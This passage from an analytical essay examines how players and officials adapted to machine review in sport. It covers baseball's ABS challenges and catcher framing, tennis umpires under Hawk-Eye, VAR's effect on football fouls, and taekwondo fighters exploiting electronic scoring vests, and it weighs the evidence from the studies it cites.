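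Estimates of framing's value to a team depend on how they count a stolen strike that the batter wins back on a challenge. The league's statisticians score framing on the umpire's first call and score challenges separately. In their example, a pitch from Enmanuel De Jesus clipped the edge of the zone, where umpires call a strike 46% of the time. The umpire called it a ball, so the catcher lost 0.46 of a strike for framing. He challenged and won, gaining a full strike for challenging, which left him 0.54 ahead. The same method gives a catcher framing credit for a stolen strike even if the batter gets the call overturned. If FanGraphs counts the same way, the 20% drop reflects only a change in umpires' first calls, and catchers lost more than that.

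Most close pitches go unchallenged. According to Baseball Savant, about 5% of pitches in 2026 were "reasonable" to challenge, meaning the umpire was wrong or the call was right but close enough to be worth a try. That is about 15 of the nearly 300 pitches in a game, but games averaged 4.35 challenges. Some of the remaining ten or so calls were correct, but many must have been mistakes that stood.

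The challenge rules help catchers keep the low-value strikes they gain by framing. For a strike of average value, 0.125 runs, a batter should be about 62% sure before he challenges, and batters who challenged were right only 49% of the time. When a catcher steals a strike early in a quiet inning, a challenge therefore often isn't worth the risk. A stolen third strike with the bases loaded is worth much more, but the batter is much more likely to challenge it. Framing should hold up best where each strike matters least, so its value in runs would fall faster than the number of stolen strikes.

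Once a team has no challenges left, the umpire's calls against its batters are final, as they were before machine review. In one Seattle game, Randy Arozarena used both of his team's challenges in the first inning, so the team could not challenge a bad call against Cal Raleigh in the ninth. The 5% figure leaves out such pitches because it counts only those a player could have challenged. A direct test would compare how often umpires call strikes on pitches just off the plate when the batting team has challenges left and when it has none. If the rate rises after the last challenge is gone, either catchers are getting more of these pitches called strikes through their own skill or umpires are taking less care, since both know the batting team cannot challenge the call.

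Catchers have also gained a legitimate skill to work on, challenging calls. J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia was almost exactly average as a framer in 2026, losing his team 0.19 runs, but Porat-Gibsh found that he had won 63 of 79 challenges by late September. Austin Wells of the New York Yankees did well at both, saving 6.57 runs by framing and winning 82 of 130 challenges. William Contreras of Milwaukee gained 5.2 runs from challenges, the most of any catcher but far fewer than the best framers used to save.

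Catchers may succeed at challenges partly because they are bad at framing. Sports Info Solutions' *Bad Pitch Framers Lead in ABS Challenge Success* (2026) points out that a poor framer loses more real strikes and so has more wrong calls to correct. Cincinnati's Tyler Stephenson won 68% of his challenges, among the best rates in the league, but ESPN's *2026-27 MLB free agency, trade grades* ranks him 55th of 56 regular catchers for framing, at nine runs below average. Challenges recover some of the strikes lost to poor framing, so teams may care less about whether a catcher can deceive an umpire.

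### More walks

The share of batters' turns that ended in a walk rose from 8.4% in 2025 to 9.4% in May 2026, then settled to about 9% by early July. FanGraphs' *More Walks, More Runs* notes that before 2026, the shortened 2020 season was the only one since 2000 with a rate of 9% or more. Scoring hardly changed, at 4.42 runs per team per game in May against 4.45 the year before.

It is hard to tell how much of the rise came from players changing their behavior. In the first weeks of 2026, 47.3% of pitches landed in the zone, down from 50.6% in 2025 and the lowest share since records began in 2008. But the zone had shrunk, so the share would have fallen even if pitchers had aimed as before. Houston's manager, Joe Espada, thought the system had pushed pitchers to throw more strikes because batters had become choosier. Batters did swing less, at 46.9% of pitches compared with 47.8% the year before.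 A batter who expects a consistent zone, and can appeal a call that seems wrong, has good reason to let a close pitch go.

Machine review makes some pitches riskier for batters to let pass. Arizona's Geraldo Perdomo said that a pitch that grazed the edge of the zone while moving away from the plate used to be called a ball and now counts as a strike, so he sometimes swings at pitches he would once have left alone. Pitchers can now also aim for pitches that look like balls but touch the machine's zone, because the catcher can appeal if the umpire is fooled. This tactic is legal, and it shows players learning the shape of the machine's zone as they once learned each umpire's.

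### When the machine calls every pitch

Framing would be worthless if ABS called every pitch, and baseball's minor leagues tested that arrangement for several years. According to Baseball-Reference's *Robot umpire*, the trials moved from independent leagues and the Arizona Fall League to Low-A, one of the lowest professional levels, in 2021 and to Triple-A, one level below the majors, in 2022. In 2023, Triple-A teams played some games each week with fully automatic calls and the rest with human calls and challenges, so the same players tried both systems.

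Full automation led to more walks and slower games. It also removed the incentive to frame, so catchers could receive the ball however they liked and focus on blocking it or throwing out runners. Many players saw framing as a craft and were sorry to lose it, though its loss would be an improvement if correct calls were the only aim. In a 2023 survey of Triple-A players and coaches, 60% preferred the challenge system, 24% preferred human umpires alone and 16% wanted the machine to call everything.

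The league knowingly chose the challenge format, which leaves some room for framing, partly because people in the game valued that skill in catchers. The trials can't show exactly how much framing this format preserves, because the strike zone's size and shape changed from one trial to another. The extra walks don't depend on the challenge format, since they also appeared when nobody could challenge.

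### Umpires adapt too

Officials under machine review are strategic agents too, because the machine now scores their work. In baseball, umpires have called fewer strikes on pitches just outside the zone. FanSided (2026) found that such calls made up 2.3% of all pitches in 2022 and 2.1% in 2024, then fell to 1.6% in 2025 and 1.5% in the first third of 2026. Nearly all of the drop came before players could use ABS to challenge calls in regular-season major-league games.

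FanSided's explanation is deterrence, with umpires adjusting early because they knew ABS was coming. But the league also graded umpires more strictly from 2025, with a smaller allowance for near misses, and that could have had the same effect without ABS. The share also depends on where pitchers throw and how often batters swing. Whatever the cause, umpires made fewer of these mistakes, so catchers lost stolen strikes that never appear in the challenge statistics.

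Some pitchers think umpires have gone further and now favour the batter. Arizona's Zac Gallen said that umpires seemed to call close pitches balls and leave it to the defence to challenge, and his teammate Merrill Kelly agreed. This could explain catchers' higher success rate, because they would have more wrongly called balls to challenge. A simpler explanation is that catchers see the pitch better. Gallen and Kelly also have an interest in how close pitches are called, since Kelly says he has always relied on them.

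Tennis offers better evidence of a tilt. Professional tournaments began letting players challenge line calls in 2006, with Hawk-Eye deciding the appeal. Some tournaments had already used Hawk-Eye, but only for broadcasting and record-keeping, so researchers can check umpires' calls from before and after the change. In *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2025) combined Hawk-Eye's record of every bounce with records of players' challenges in 698 men's singles matches, 109 of them from before review. They treated Hawk-Eye's readings as the truth, although these have an average error of 3.6 millimetres.

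Before review, umpires got 13.9% of close calls (those within 100 millimetres of a line) wrong. Under review, the rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 8%, after adjusting for differences between points and matches. The unadjusted fall is slightly larger and statistically significant, but the adjusted fall is not, so the evidence that umpires became more accurate overall is fairly weak.

There is much stronger evidence that umpires changed which mistakes they made. Under review, errors on balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out rose by 8.5 percentage points, or 34%, from about a quarter of calls to about a third, while errors on balls that landed just in fell. Umpires had become more willing to call very close balls in, doing so 49% of the time, up from 42.8% before review.

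The appeal procedure gave umpires a reason to favor calling balls in. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, a successful challenge ends the point and the right player wins it. If the umpire wrongly calls a ball out, play has already stopped and the rally can't resume. The umpire must then decide whether the other player could have reached the ball, and replay the point or award it, often in front of an angry player and a crowd that has just watched the mistake on a big screen.

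Almog and colleagues built a model of umpires with limited attention and estimated that, under review, they cared 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out. As a rough calculation, an umpire who minds wrongly calling a ball out and wrongly calling it in equally should call it out when he is more than 50% sure that it was. If wrongly calling it out is 1.37 times as bad, he should wait until he is about 58% sure. He would then call in some balls that he would once have called out, even though his eyesight hasn't changed.

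Review may also have made umpires pay more attention to shots other than serves, where errors on close calls fell by 2.3 percentage points, or about 17%. Errors on serves did not fall overall, and on serves within 20 millimetres of the line they rose by 7.3 points, perhaps because umpires were already concentrating as hard as they could. The shift towards calling balls in took more than a year to develop fully, and tournaments had not told umpires to make it. It was clearest in the early rounds, where tournaments use less experienced officials.

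The comparison is limited because only seven tournaments supplied matches from before review, and the study had too little data to compare them with tournaments that went without review in the same period. A general change in umpiring around 2006 could therefore explain part of the result. But umpires shifted towards the error that is easier to correct, specifically on the balls where they were least sure, and the appeal procedure explains this pattern better.

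Daniel Martin, one of the four economists, told Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) that final decisions are far better with Hawk-Eye, even though umpires' own calls got worse in places. The improvement applies to the calls players challenge. Players rarely ran out of challenges, but on close balls they challenged only about 45% of the wrong "out" calls and 42% of the wrong "in" calls. The other wrong calls stood, and more of them than before were balls that had landed just out but were called in.

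## Do footballers foul less under video review?

A footballer who pulls a shirt or dives to win a penalty breaks a rule, unlike a catcher who frames a pitch. Video review raises the chance of getting caught for some of these violations but not others. If players respond to that chance, they should commit fewer of the violations that officials review on video, and perhaps more of the others.

### What video officials may review

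The video assistant referee (VAR) checks every goal, penalty incident and possible red card, but may intervene only for clear errors and serious missed incidents. Under IFAB's *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol*, the referee must first make a decision as if there were no VAR, even if that decision is to let play continue. A goal check includes the attacking move that led to the goal, so an attacker's foul in midfield can get his team's goal disallowed, but the VAR has no reason to look at the same foul if the move leads to no goal or other reviewable incident.

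The officials on the pitch decide ordinary free kicks, throw-ins, added time and most yellow cards without video review. Once play has restarted, the referee can review an earlier incident only to correct mistaken identity or to punish serious misconduct such as violence, spitting or biting.

Starting in the 2026/27 season, IFAB's *Law changes 2026/27* (2026) lets the VAR review red cards that result from a clearly wrong second yellow. In England's Premier League, the VAR may review a second yellow card that the referee has shown, but not one that the referee should have shown (Shaw, *Premier League confirms rule changes for 2026-27*, 2026). The change can therefore reduce false alarms but not missed violations. A player who already has a yellow card runs the same risk of being sent off as before when he trips an opponent in midfield.

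### Germany's first season with VAR

A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a group that adopted a measure with the change over the same period in a similar group that did not. If the two groups had been following parallel trends beforehand, the second group's change shows how the first would probably have changed without the measure.

Germany's top division, the Bundesliga, adopted VAR in 2017/18, two years before the second division. Trestcov compared the two divisions from 2015/16 to 2017/18, using nearly 50,000 player appearances. Trestcov counted penalty fouls, which defenders commit inside their own penalty area, and severe fouls, which earn a yellow or red card. Both types of foul had followed similar trends in the two divisions before VAR arrived.

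Trestcov analysed the referee's first calls separately from the final ones to distinguish deterrence from better detection. The first calls show what the referee would have recorded alone, and the final calls include the VAR's corrections. If referees judge as they did before VAR, a fall in first calls means that players are fouling less.

| Bundesliga, 2017/18 | Penalty fouls | Severe fouls |
|---|---|---|
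| Referees' first calls | 77 | 42 |
| Cancelled after review | 9 | 4 |
| Added after review | 25 | 5 |
| Final calls | 93 | 43 |
| Rise in detection | 37% | 13% |
| Estimated fall in fouls committed | 32% | 28% |

The detection figures are based on the assumption that every final call was correct. Referees gave 77 penalties, nine of them wrongly, so they had found 68 real penalty fouls. The VAR added 25 more, an increase of 37%. Final penalty calls rose relative to the second division because better detection outweighed any deterrence.

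Severe fouls fell at once, but penalty fouls fell only after about 12 games. Trestcov suggests that players could easily guess that cameras would catch violent conduct, whereas a soft hold might escape notice even on video. Defenders may also find it harder to restrain themselves close to goal.

The estimated percentage falls in the table look too large compared with the study's own regression results. In the first calls, penalty fouls fell by 0.031 after 12 games, about a tenth of the Bundesliga average of 0.30 in the same data. Severe fouls fell by 0.031 per player per match from an average of about 0.15, or about a fifth. Both results still point to fewer fouls.

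The two figures for severe fouls also cover different offences. The 42 first calls must be red cards, since Bundesliga players collect more than a thousand yellow cards a season. The 28% fall includes yellow cards, which the VAR could not review. Deterrence could still explain the fall, because a player who lunges into a tackle doesn't know whether he will get a yellow or a red card.

### Did the players change, or the referees?

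VAR overturned only 34 penalty decisions and nine red-card decisions in that Bundesliga season. If VAR had added two fewer red cards, detection would have risen by 8% instead of 13%. Across all types of decision, VAR prevented 64 errors, or about one every five matches, according to German football association figures cited in *Monitoring experts* (Holder, Ehrmann and König, 2021).

Trestcov's split between detection and deterrence also depends on referees making first calls as they did before VAR. Suppose referees used to give 80 penalties a season, but now let play continue in ten of the harder cases because they trust the VAR to step in, and the VAR awards all ten. First calls have fallen by an eighth, from 80 to 70, and the VAR seems to have raised detection by a seventh, although players have committed as many fouls as before. More cautious refereeing could therefore produce both of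 the study's main results.

To check for this, Trestcov looked at second-division matches in 2017/18, where some referees had already worked with VAR in the top division. Those referees did not call significantly more or fewer penalties or severe fouls than their colleagues. But the check used only 468 observations and could have missed a very large change. Its 95% interval runs from 0.31 fewer penalties to 0.39 more, in a division that averaged 0.24. The matches also had no VAR, so nobody could correct the referees, and the result is weak evidence of how they call a match with VAR.

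Tennis umpires changed which errors they made once players could appeal, and football referees may adapt to video review during a match. In *Football referees issue more yellow cards following VAR interventions*, Samuel, Galily and colleagues (2024) examined 120 interventions over penalty incidents in Israel's top division. Yellow cards rose afterwards but fouls did not, which suggests that referees had become stricter. Some of the rise might have happened anyway, since players tend to get more cards late in a match as they tire and lose their tempers.

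The strongest evidence that players changed their behaviour comes from matches without VAR. Trestcov followed players from the German, Italian and Portuguese leagues, which all adopted VAR in 2017/18, into the Champions League and Europa League, which had not. These players committed 15 to 20% fewer fouls there than expected, judging by players from other leagues, and the effect was larger for those who had played more than 20 matches with VAR. Referees in these competitions had no video official to rely on, so cautious first calls can't explain the difference. However, the data cover only one season after the change, and clubs from those three countries may have altered their style of play for other reasons.

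Trestcov also found that players fouled less after VAR had punished them personally, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The estimated drop was 0.052 penalty fouls a match, nearly five times the average Bundesliga player's rate of about 0.011 (93 penalties in some 8,300 appearances). Players selected because they have just given away a penalty will have unusually bad records up to that point, and will probably look better afterwards whether or not they have learned anything. The equivalent result for red cards rests on at most five added cards. There was some sign that players gave away fewer penalties after seeing VAR punish somebody else, but only in one of two versions of the analysis.

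Edinburgh Napier University researchers interviewed ten players in Scotland's top division, one of whom said that "you think about VAR when you tackle", Caribbean Focus reported. The players described feeling anxious and hesitant after VAR interventions. If these accounts are accurate, some players may be pulling out of fair tackles as well as foul ones, which would lower the foul count but harm the game.

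### England and other competitions

English football allows a similar comparison because the Premier League adopted VAR in 2019/20 and the second-tier Championship did not. *When technology meets judgment* (Johansen, Byrkjedal and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2018/19 and 2023/24 seasons. Red cards and penalties each rose by 0.07 a match in the Premier League relative to the Championship, or about 27 of each over a season.

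| Per match | Premier League, 2018/19 | Premier League, 2023/24 | Championship, 2018/19 | Championship, 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cards | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Penalties | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Most of the gap comes from the Championship, where penalties fell by 0.06 a match, while in the Premier League they rose by only 0.01. VAR may have held the Premier League's figure up if penalties were becoming rarer across English football. But if something unusual happened in the Championship in 2023/24, the result has little to do with VAR. One season on each side isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

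The study's margins of error are also too small. Its standard errors match those you would get by using the spread between teams' season averages in place of the spread between single matches, which is far larger. A rough calculation that treats red cards and penalties as rare, independent events gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.07 for red cards and 0.09 for penalties. With those margins, the red-card result is borderline and the penalty result could easily be chance.

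A master's thesis with more data supports the rise in penalties but not the rise in red cards. Simão (2024), in *The Impact of VAR on Refereeing Behaviour in Football*, compared the same two divisions over ten seasons and controlled for differences between referees and teams. Penalties rose by roughly 0.06 a match relative to the Championship, but only in matches involving the six biggest clubs. Fouls fell by about 4%, which was only just statistically significant, and there was no clear change in yellow or red cards.

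Simão also found that VAR cancelled more penalties in the Premier League than it awarded. Its corrections must therefore have lowered the total, so the increase came from referees' first calls. Simão suggests that referees award penalties more confidently when they know someone will correct a mistake, especially in big matches where an error would bring heavy criticism. That is the opposite of the caution that might explain the German results. Players may also have committed more penalty fouls, but there is no obvious reason VAR would encourage that.

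Studies elsewhere mostly compare matches before and after VAR, without a control group. *The influence of the video assistant referee* (Kubayi, 2026) compares the 2015 and 2023 Africa Cup of Nations. *Does video assistant referee technology change the magnitude and direction of home advantage and referee bias* (Işın and Yi, 2024) uses 1,838 matches from Turkey's top division. *The effect of the video assistant referee (VAR) on referees' decisions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares the 2015 and 2019 Women's World Cups.

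| Competition | Compared with | Fouls | Penalties | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premier League (Simão) | Championship | down about 4% | up | no clear change |
| Turkey (Işın and Yi) | earlier seasons | down 16% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Africa Cup of Nations (Kubayi) | 2015 tournament | down about 22% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Women's World Cup (Zhang and colleagues) | 2015 tournament | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

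The biggest falls come from the studies with the weakest designs. The two African tournaments were eight years apart, and the number of teams grew from 16 to 24 between them. The Turkish study has far more matches, but its design can't separate the effect of VAR from a general trend towards fewer fouls. At the Women's World Cup, fouls fell from 22.9 to 22.2 a match, but with only 52 matches in each tournament, the true change could have been anything from a fall of 3.4 to a rise of 2.0, so the result doesn't rule out a real effect.

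In Turkey and Africa, it was mostly ordinary fouls, which the VAR does not review, that became rarer, while the numbers of penalties and red cards hardly changed. If players track the risk for each kind of foul, deterrence should reduce reviewed fouls more than ordinary ones. It might still have reduced fouls in the penalty area without lowering the number of penalties, because the VAR catches more of the fouls that remain. But deterrence would not explain the fall in ordinary fouls. Players may have become more careful everywhere, as they seem to have done in European competitions without VAR, or referees may have let more minor contact go.

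We can learn even less about players from offside counts. Kubayi's estimates imply that offside calls almost halved between the two African tournaments, but VAR changed how assistant referees make those calls. IFAB tells them to delay the flag when an attacker is about to score or has a clear run at goal. If the attack then ends with the defenders in possession, the assistant may leave the flag down, and the offside is not counted. Teams may also have changed how they defend, but the count would fall even if players behaved as before.

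### Adding a human referee

An extra referee makes players more likely to be caught for any foul, not just those near goal or worth a red card. Trestcov cites a 1984 study of college basketball by Robert McCormick and Robert Tollison, which found that about 30% fewer fouls were called when a third referee joined the usual two. Three referees should catch a larger share of fouls than two, so the number committed would have fallen by even more. But Hutchinson and Yates published a correction to the study in 2007, and the original figure is not safe to rely on.

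The evidence for deterrence is weaker in ice hockey. Steven Levitt used the National Hockey League's two-referee experiment to test Becker's model in 2002, and Heckelman and Yates found no significant deterrence in the same experiment in 2003. Unlike Trestcov, Heckelman and Yates had no record of what one referee would have called before the other stepped in, so they had to estimate detection and deterrence from penalty totals.

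Football players may have more reason to respond to video review than basketball or hockey players. Teams score fewer than three goals between them in a typical match, so a penalty kick can easily decide the result. A basketball foul usually gives away a point or two out of dozens, and a minor hockey penalty leaves a team one player short for two minutes. The importance of a penalty kick would help to explain why review might deter penalty fouls even though the VAR adds only a couple of dozen penalties a season.

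### Diving, holding and time-wasting

There is little direct evidence of displacement in football. In *The Changing Art of "Housery" in The Age of VAR*, Sotamaa and Paul (2024) expect multi-camera review to push players towards entirely new tricks, but describe its effect on fouling and delaying tactics as under-researched. Most studies count fouls, cards and penalties from official match data, so they leave out offences the officials missed. They also rarely record where fouls took place, which would show whether defenders had moved their fouls out of the penalty area.

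An increase in yellow cards could be a sign that players have shifted towards fouls outside review, because a cynical foul in midfield usually brings a yellow and isn't reviewed. Johansen and colleagues found 0.37 more yellow cards a match in the Premier League relative to the Championship. But yellow-card rates in the two divisions were already moving differently before VAR, and Simão found no clear change over a longer period. In Germany, the combined number of yellow and red cards fell. These results don't show a consistent shift towards fouls outside review.

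Bookings for diving have dropped in England. According to SportsLens' *The Dark Art of Diving and VAR*, Premier League referees gave an average of 25 a season in the 2010s, but two in more than 200 matches after 8 March 2020. At the old rate, there would have been about 13 in 200 matches. Players may have stopped diving because replays expose them, or referees may have stopped booking divers and left doubtful penalty claims to the VAR. Most of those matches took place in empty stadiums during the pandemic, which could have affected both players and referees.

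Review gives players less reason to fall without contact, but it may do little to discourage exaggeration. If a defender touches an attacker lightly and the attacker throws himself down, awarding a penalty may not be a clear and obvious error, in which case the VAR should not intervene. Attackers therefore have an incentive to seek slight contact before they fall. Bookings alone cannot show whether this happens more often now. A better test would have reviewers who don't know the referee's decisions count falls with and without contact in recordings from before and after VAR.

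Holding at corners is a clearer example of a blind spot. Attackers could hold a defender or goalkeeper while the corner taker prepared to kick, then let go before the ball was in play. Under the earlier rules, the VAR could not use such an offence to rule out the goal that followed. Football365's *More VAR, fewer tactical timeouts and advert breaks among law changes* called this a loophole. In May 2026, IFAB (2026) let video officials at that summer's World Cup recommend a review if an attacking team's clear offence before a corner or free kick directly affected a goal, penalty or card. If the referee agrees, the team must take the kick again.

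Committing a foul a second or two earlier, before the kick instead of after it, would be displacement in time. The rule change shows that IFAB thought the gap worth closing, but not how often teams exploited it or whether they did so more after VAR arrived. Holding by defenders is a different problem. The VAR can review it, but often has to judge whether a brief tug is serious enough that not penalising it was a clear error.

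Video review covers almost no time-wasting, and the rule-makers have tackled it by other means. From 2026/27, if a team stalls over a throw-in or goal kick, the referee can start a five-second countdown with a raised hand. If time runs out, the other team gets the throw-in, or a corner in place of the goal kick. If a substituted player takes more than ten seconds to leave the pitch, his replacement must wait at least a minute to come on. These small penalties take away what the team hoped to gain by delaying.

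There is no good evidence that VAR increased time-wasting. Matches grew longer by about six and a half minutes between the two African tournaments and by just over two minutes between the two Women's World Cups, but reviews may account for much of that. Neither study measured how long the ball was in play.

Goalkeepers can still get around the new limits on delay. An outfield player whose injury stops play must usually stay off the pitch for a minute after the restart, but an injured goalkeeper can remain. A goalkeeper can therefore fake an injury to give the team a rest, at little risk. IFAB has approved trials of ways to deter these "tactical" injuries, which are hard to distinguish from real ones using a countdown or a replay.

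## What did athletes change when sensors began to award points?

In taekwondo, sensors determine whether a kick to the body was hard enough to score, and no official can overrule the result. In football, the referee still makes the final decision after a video review.

Before electronic scoring, taekwondo judges around the mat gave a point for a kick to the trunk if it hit the scoring area, made a sound and had a clear visible impact. Losing coaches often disputed these decisions, and some accused judges of favouritism. According to *Rule and equipment modification issues in World Taekwondo Federation (WTF) competition* (2015), the governing body changed its rules and equipment after scandals among its leaders, complaints that matches were dull and a demand from the International Olympic Committee for more transparent scoring. It first tried an electronic vest at a tournament in 2007, then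 used electronic vests at the 2009 world championships and the 2012 Olympics.

### How a vest scores a kick

The vest contains pressure and proximity sensors, and the fighters' socks contain magnets. A kick scores if the sock comes close enough to register and the impact passes a threshold that depends on the weight division. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *High-Performance Gel Design for Flexible Pressure-Sensing Films in Taekwondo Applications*, measured thresholds of 0.6 to 1.07 megapascals across the eight Olympic divisions. They also describe clean, loud kicks to the right place that a judge would have rewarded but that did not score on the vest. This is partly because electronic vests are expensive and teams own few of them, so athletes train mostly in ordinary vests and may perfect kicks that only a judge would reward.

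Posture may affect the reading as well as force. In *Correlation analysis between biomechanical characteristics of lower extremities during front roundhouse kick* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2024), 15 athletes kicked a dummy wearing an electronic vest while cameras tracked their joints. Readings were higher when the athlete bent the supporting knee more (a correlation of 0.57), but had no clear relationship with how hard the supporting leg pushed against the floor. If posture does affect the score, fighters can train to exploit this systematic error. But the study tested nearly 20 relationships on only 15 athletes, so one or two could look strong by chance.

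### Two university championships

*Comparison of Patterns of Skill Actions between Analog and Electronic Protectors* (Cho, Eom and Jang, 2020) compares a tournament that used judges with one that used sensors. The researchers filmed 55 matches at a Korean university championship in 2011, where judges scored every kick, and 55 at the World University Championship in 2012, where fighters wore electronic vests. The headgear had no sensors, so people scored kicks to the head at both events. Observers replayed the recordings and noted the type of every kick and whether it scored.

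In the table, a roundhouse swings the leg in an arc, a turning kick involves a spin, and a pushing kick drives the foot straight forward.

| Type of kick | Share of all kicks, judges | Share of all kicks, sensors | Kicks that scored, judges | Kicks that scored, sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundhouse to body | 56.5% | 44.7% | 39.4% | 10.7% |
| Double roundhouse to body | 8.6% | 7.6% | 29.7% | 7.9% |
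| Turning kick to body | 13.5% | 8.7% | 21.6% | 7.0% |
| Pushing kick to body | 11.1% | 19.3% | 15.6% | 5.0% |
| Any kick to head | 10.4% | 19.8% | 26.2% | 12.6% |
| All kicks | 2,433 kicks | 2,483 kicks | 32.2% | 9.5% |

The two fighters in a match threw about 45 kicks between them at each event, but the number that scored fell from about 14 to about four. Kicks to the head nearly doubled as a share of the total. Fighters seem to have shifted towards the head because a human judge still awarded the points there.

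The weight divisions complicate that reading. The vest gave lighter and heavier fighters a similar reason to aim higher, but head kicks rose from 6.5% to 33.5% of all kicks in the lighter divisions and fell from 13.3% to 1.4% in the heavier ones. Heavier fighters threw 15 of the 491 head kicks at the electronic tournament. Flexibility can't easily explain this, because under the judges heavier fighters had aimed a larger share of their kicks at the head than lighter fighters did.

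The two tournaments also drew different athletes. One was a Korean championship and the other was international, and although Cho and colleagues describe the skill levels as similar, national styles may differ. Their statistical tests treat each of the 4,916 kicks as independent, but fighters repeat their favourite kicks, so a few head-kick specialists in the lighter divisions could account for much of the rise.

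Head kicks also provide a rough check on how much of the fall in scoring the sensors caused. People judged head kicks at both tournaments, so the vest sensors can't have directly caused their success rate to halve. Fighters may have tried more speculative head kicks, or the international field may have defended better. If better defence also halved the success rate of body kicks, it would account for the drop from 32.9% to about 16%, and the sensors would account for only the remaining drop to 8.7%.

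The points awarded for a head kick may have changed too. Cho and colleagues say that they rose from one to three under rules that first appeared at the 2012 Olympics, while spinning kicks earned an extra point. If a head kick was worth three points and a plain body kick one at both tournaments, a roundhouse to the body earned an average of 0.39 points under the judges and 0.11 under the sensors, while a head kick earned 0.79 and 0.38. The head kick went from earning twice as much as the roundhouse to three and a half times as much, so the vest alone could have made the head a better target. But if a head kick was worth only one point at the Korean event, it earned less there than a roundhouse, and the new points would have changed fighters' incentives more than the sensors did.

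Cho and colleagues suggest that fighters replaced complicated kicks with simple ones just forceful enough to activate the sensors. Turning kicks did become rarer, almost entirely in the lighter divisions, where they fell from 15% of kicks to 6.7%. But they did no worse against roundhouses under the sensors, scoring about 65% as often, compared with 55% under the judges. Pushing kicks fit the explanation even less well, since fighters used them far more at the electronic tournament but scored with only 24 out of 479. They may have used them to keep an opponent at a distance or to set up another kick.

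### The front leg

Elite fighters showed stronger signs of adaptation a few years later. Moenig (2017), in *Dominant features and negative trends in the current World Taekwondo Federation (WTF)*, counted the kicks of eight men in four world championship finals in 2007, before the sensors, and eight in 2015. A front-leg kick travels a shorter distance than a back-leg kick and exposes the fighter to fewer counterattacks, but it is usually weaker, and judges had rewarded it less often.

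| Average per fighter | 2007, judges | 2015, sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Front-leg kicks | 5.5 | 78.8 |
| Back-leg kicks | 24.5 | 27.1 |

The ratio went from about one front-leg kick for every five back-leg kicks to about three front-leg kicks for every back-leg kick. On average, fighters threw slightly more back-leg kicks than before and many more front-leg kicks, although Moenig concludes that front-leg kicks had mostly replaced back-leg ones. Three of the eight finalists in 2015 raised the back-leg average by throwing more than 50 each, while the other five threw 18 or fewer. The most extreme was Radik Isayev of Azerbaijan, who is over two metres tall and kicked 98 times with his front leg and five times with his back leg.

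Moenig is an open critic of the sensors and chose finals that were available in full on YouTube. He also counted kicks in which the leg wasn't fully extended, so some of the new front-leg kicks may have been feints or blocks. The sensors weren't the only change either, since the governing body had reduced the fighting area, penalised stalling and added points for head and turning kicks. The American champion Steven Lopez had built his style around the front leg before electronic vests arrived. Still, a fourteenfold rise is far too large to attribute to loose counting, and one would expect fighters to use light kicks if the threshold is low.

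Video replay contributed to the push towards lighter contact in head kicks. From 2009 officials could review a disputed head kick on video, which showed whether the foot had touched the head but not how hard. The governing body therefore told judges to give points for any contact, and for a time in 2013 and 2014 the written rules set the same standard. A fighter could now get three points for brushing an opponent's face. Tournaments began using headgear with sensors in 2014 and 2015, but according to Moenig its threshold was so low that almost any kick that made contact scored.

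### Monkey kicks and scorpion kicks

Fighters also invented kicks that judges would probably never have rewarded. In the monkey kick, a fighter close to an opponent swings a foot up and inwards and taps the vest with its inner edge. An Iranian fighter used it heavily at the 2015 world championships. In the scorpion kick, the fighter spins and swings the foot up from below to the back of the opponent's head. A modified back kick leaves out the upper-body turn that gives a proper back kick its force. The vest registers any contact from a sock that presses hard enough, and Moenig notes that athletes can sometimes score on themselves.

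None of these kicks broke a rule when they first appeared, but they defeated the purpose of a full-contact sport, which was to reward blows that would trouble a real opponent. Korean officials later began to penalise the monkey kick and deduct any points it scored. This restored some of the discretion that the sensors had removed, and it depended on officials recognising the kick.

Monkey kicks may be hard to recognize at full speed. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Development of an Inertial Sensor Module for Categorizing Anomalous Kicks in Taekwondo*, say that neither the naked eye nor the vest can reliably tell one from a roundhouse. They attached motion sensors to the spine, pelvis and ankles of instructors and trained a program on their kicks. In a test of 40 kicks against a fixed target, the program identified every monkey kick and mistook one roundhouse for a monkey kick. That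 is promising, but nobody in the test was trying to fool the program. A fighter who knew how it worked might find a movement halfway between the two kicks.

Helmets have a similar problem, because kicks to the head are legal but punches are not. Qureshi and Krishnan (2022), in *Design and Analysis of Electronic Head Protector for Taekwondo Sports*, report that both approved makes of scoring equipment have awarded points for illegal hits. They built a helmet that distinguished roundhouse kicks from punches with 90% accuracy on a dummy. However, a master-level trainer threw all the kicks and a trainee threw all the punches, so the program may have partly learned to distinguish the two people.

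### World Taekwondo changes the rules

The governing body, now called World Taekwondo, has tried to discourage light kicks and encourage difficult ones. In 2016 it began to penalise fighters for lifting a leg to block a kick, or for keeping it in the air for more than three seconds to hold off an opponent. Each penalty gives the other fighter a point, and Moenig feared that penalties would decide many matches. In 2018 it raised the value of a turning kick to four points for the body and five for the head. It also began to penalise an "alternative foot technique", though its announcement did not define the term (World Taekwondo, 2018).

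Extra points may not be enough to bring back turning kicks. Assuming a turning kick was worth two points and a roundhouse one, turning kicks at the 2012 tournament already earned more on average (0.14 points versus 0.11), but fighters still threw five times as many roundhouses. A spinning fighter briefly turns away from the opponent and may get kicked in return, a risk the averages don't include.

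World Taekwondo's *Amendment Proposal to the WT Competition Rules and Interpretations*, effective from January 2026, now requires a kick to the head to land with a "proper level of impact" and makes a turning kick to the head worth six points. When the headgear has sensors, coaches can no longer ask for a replay of a head kick that did not score, which removes one way to win points for a light touch. The referee can still ask for a replay, and must do so after starting a count over a fighter who was hurt by an unscored kick. A hard kick that the headgear failed to register can therefore still score after a replay.

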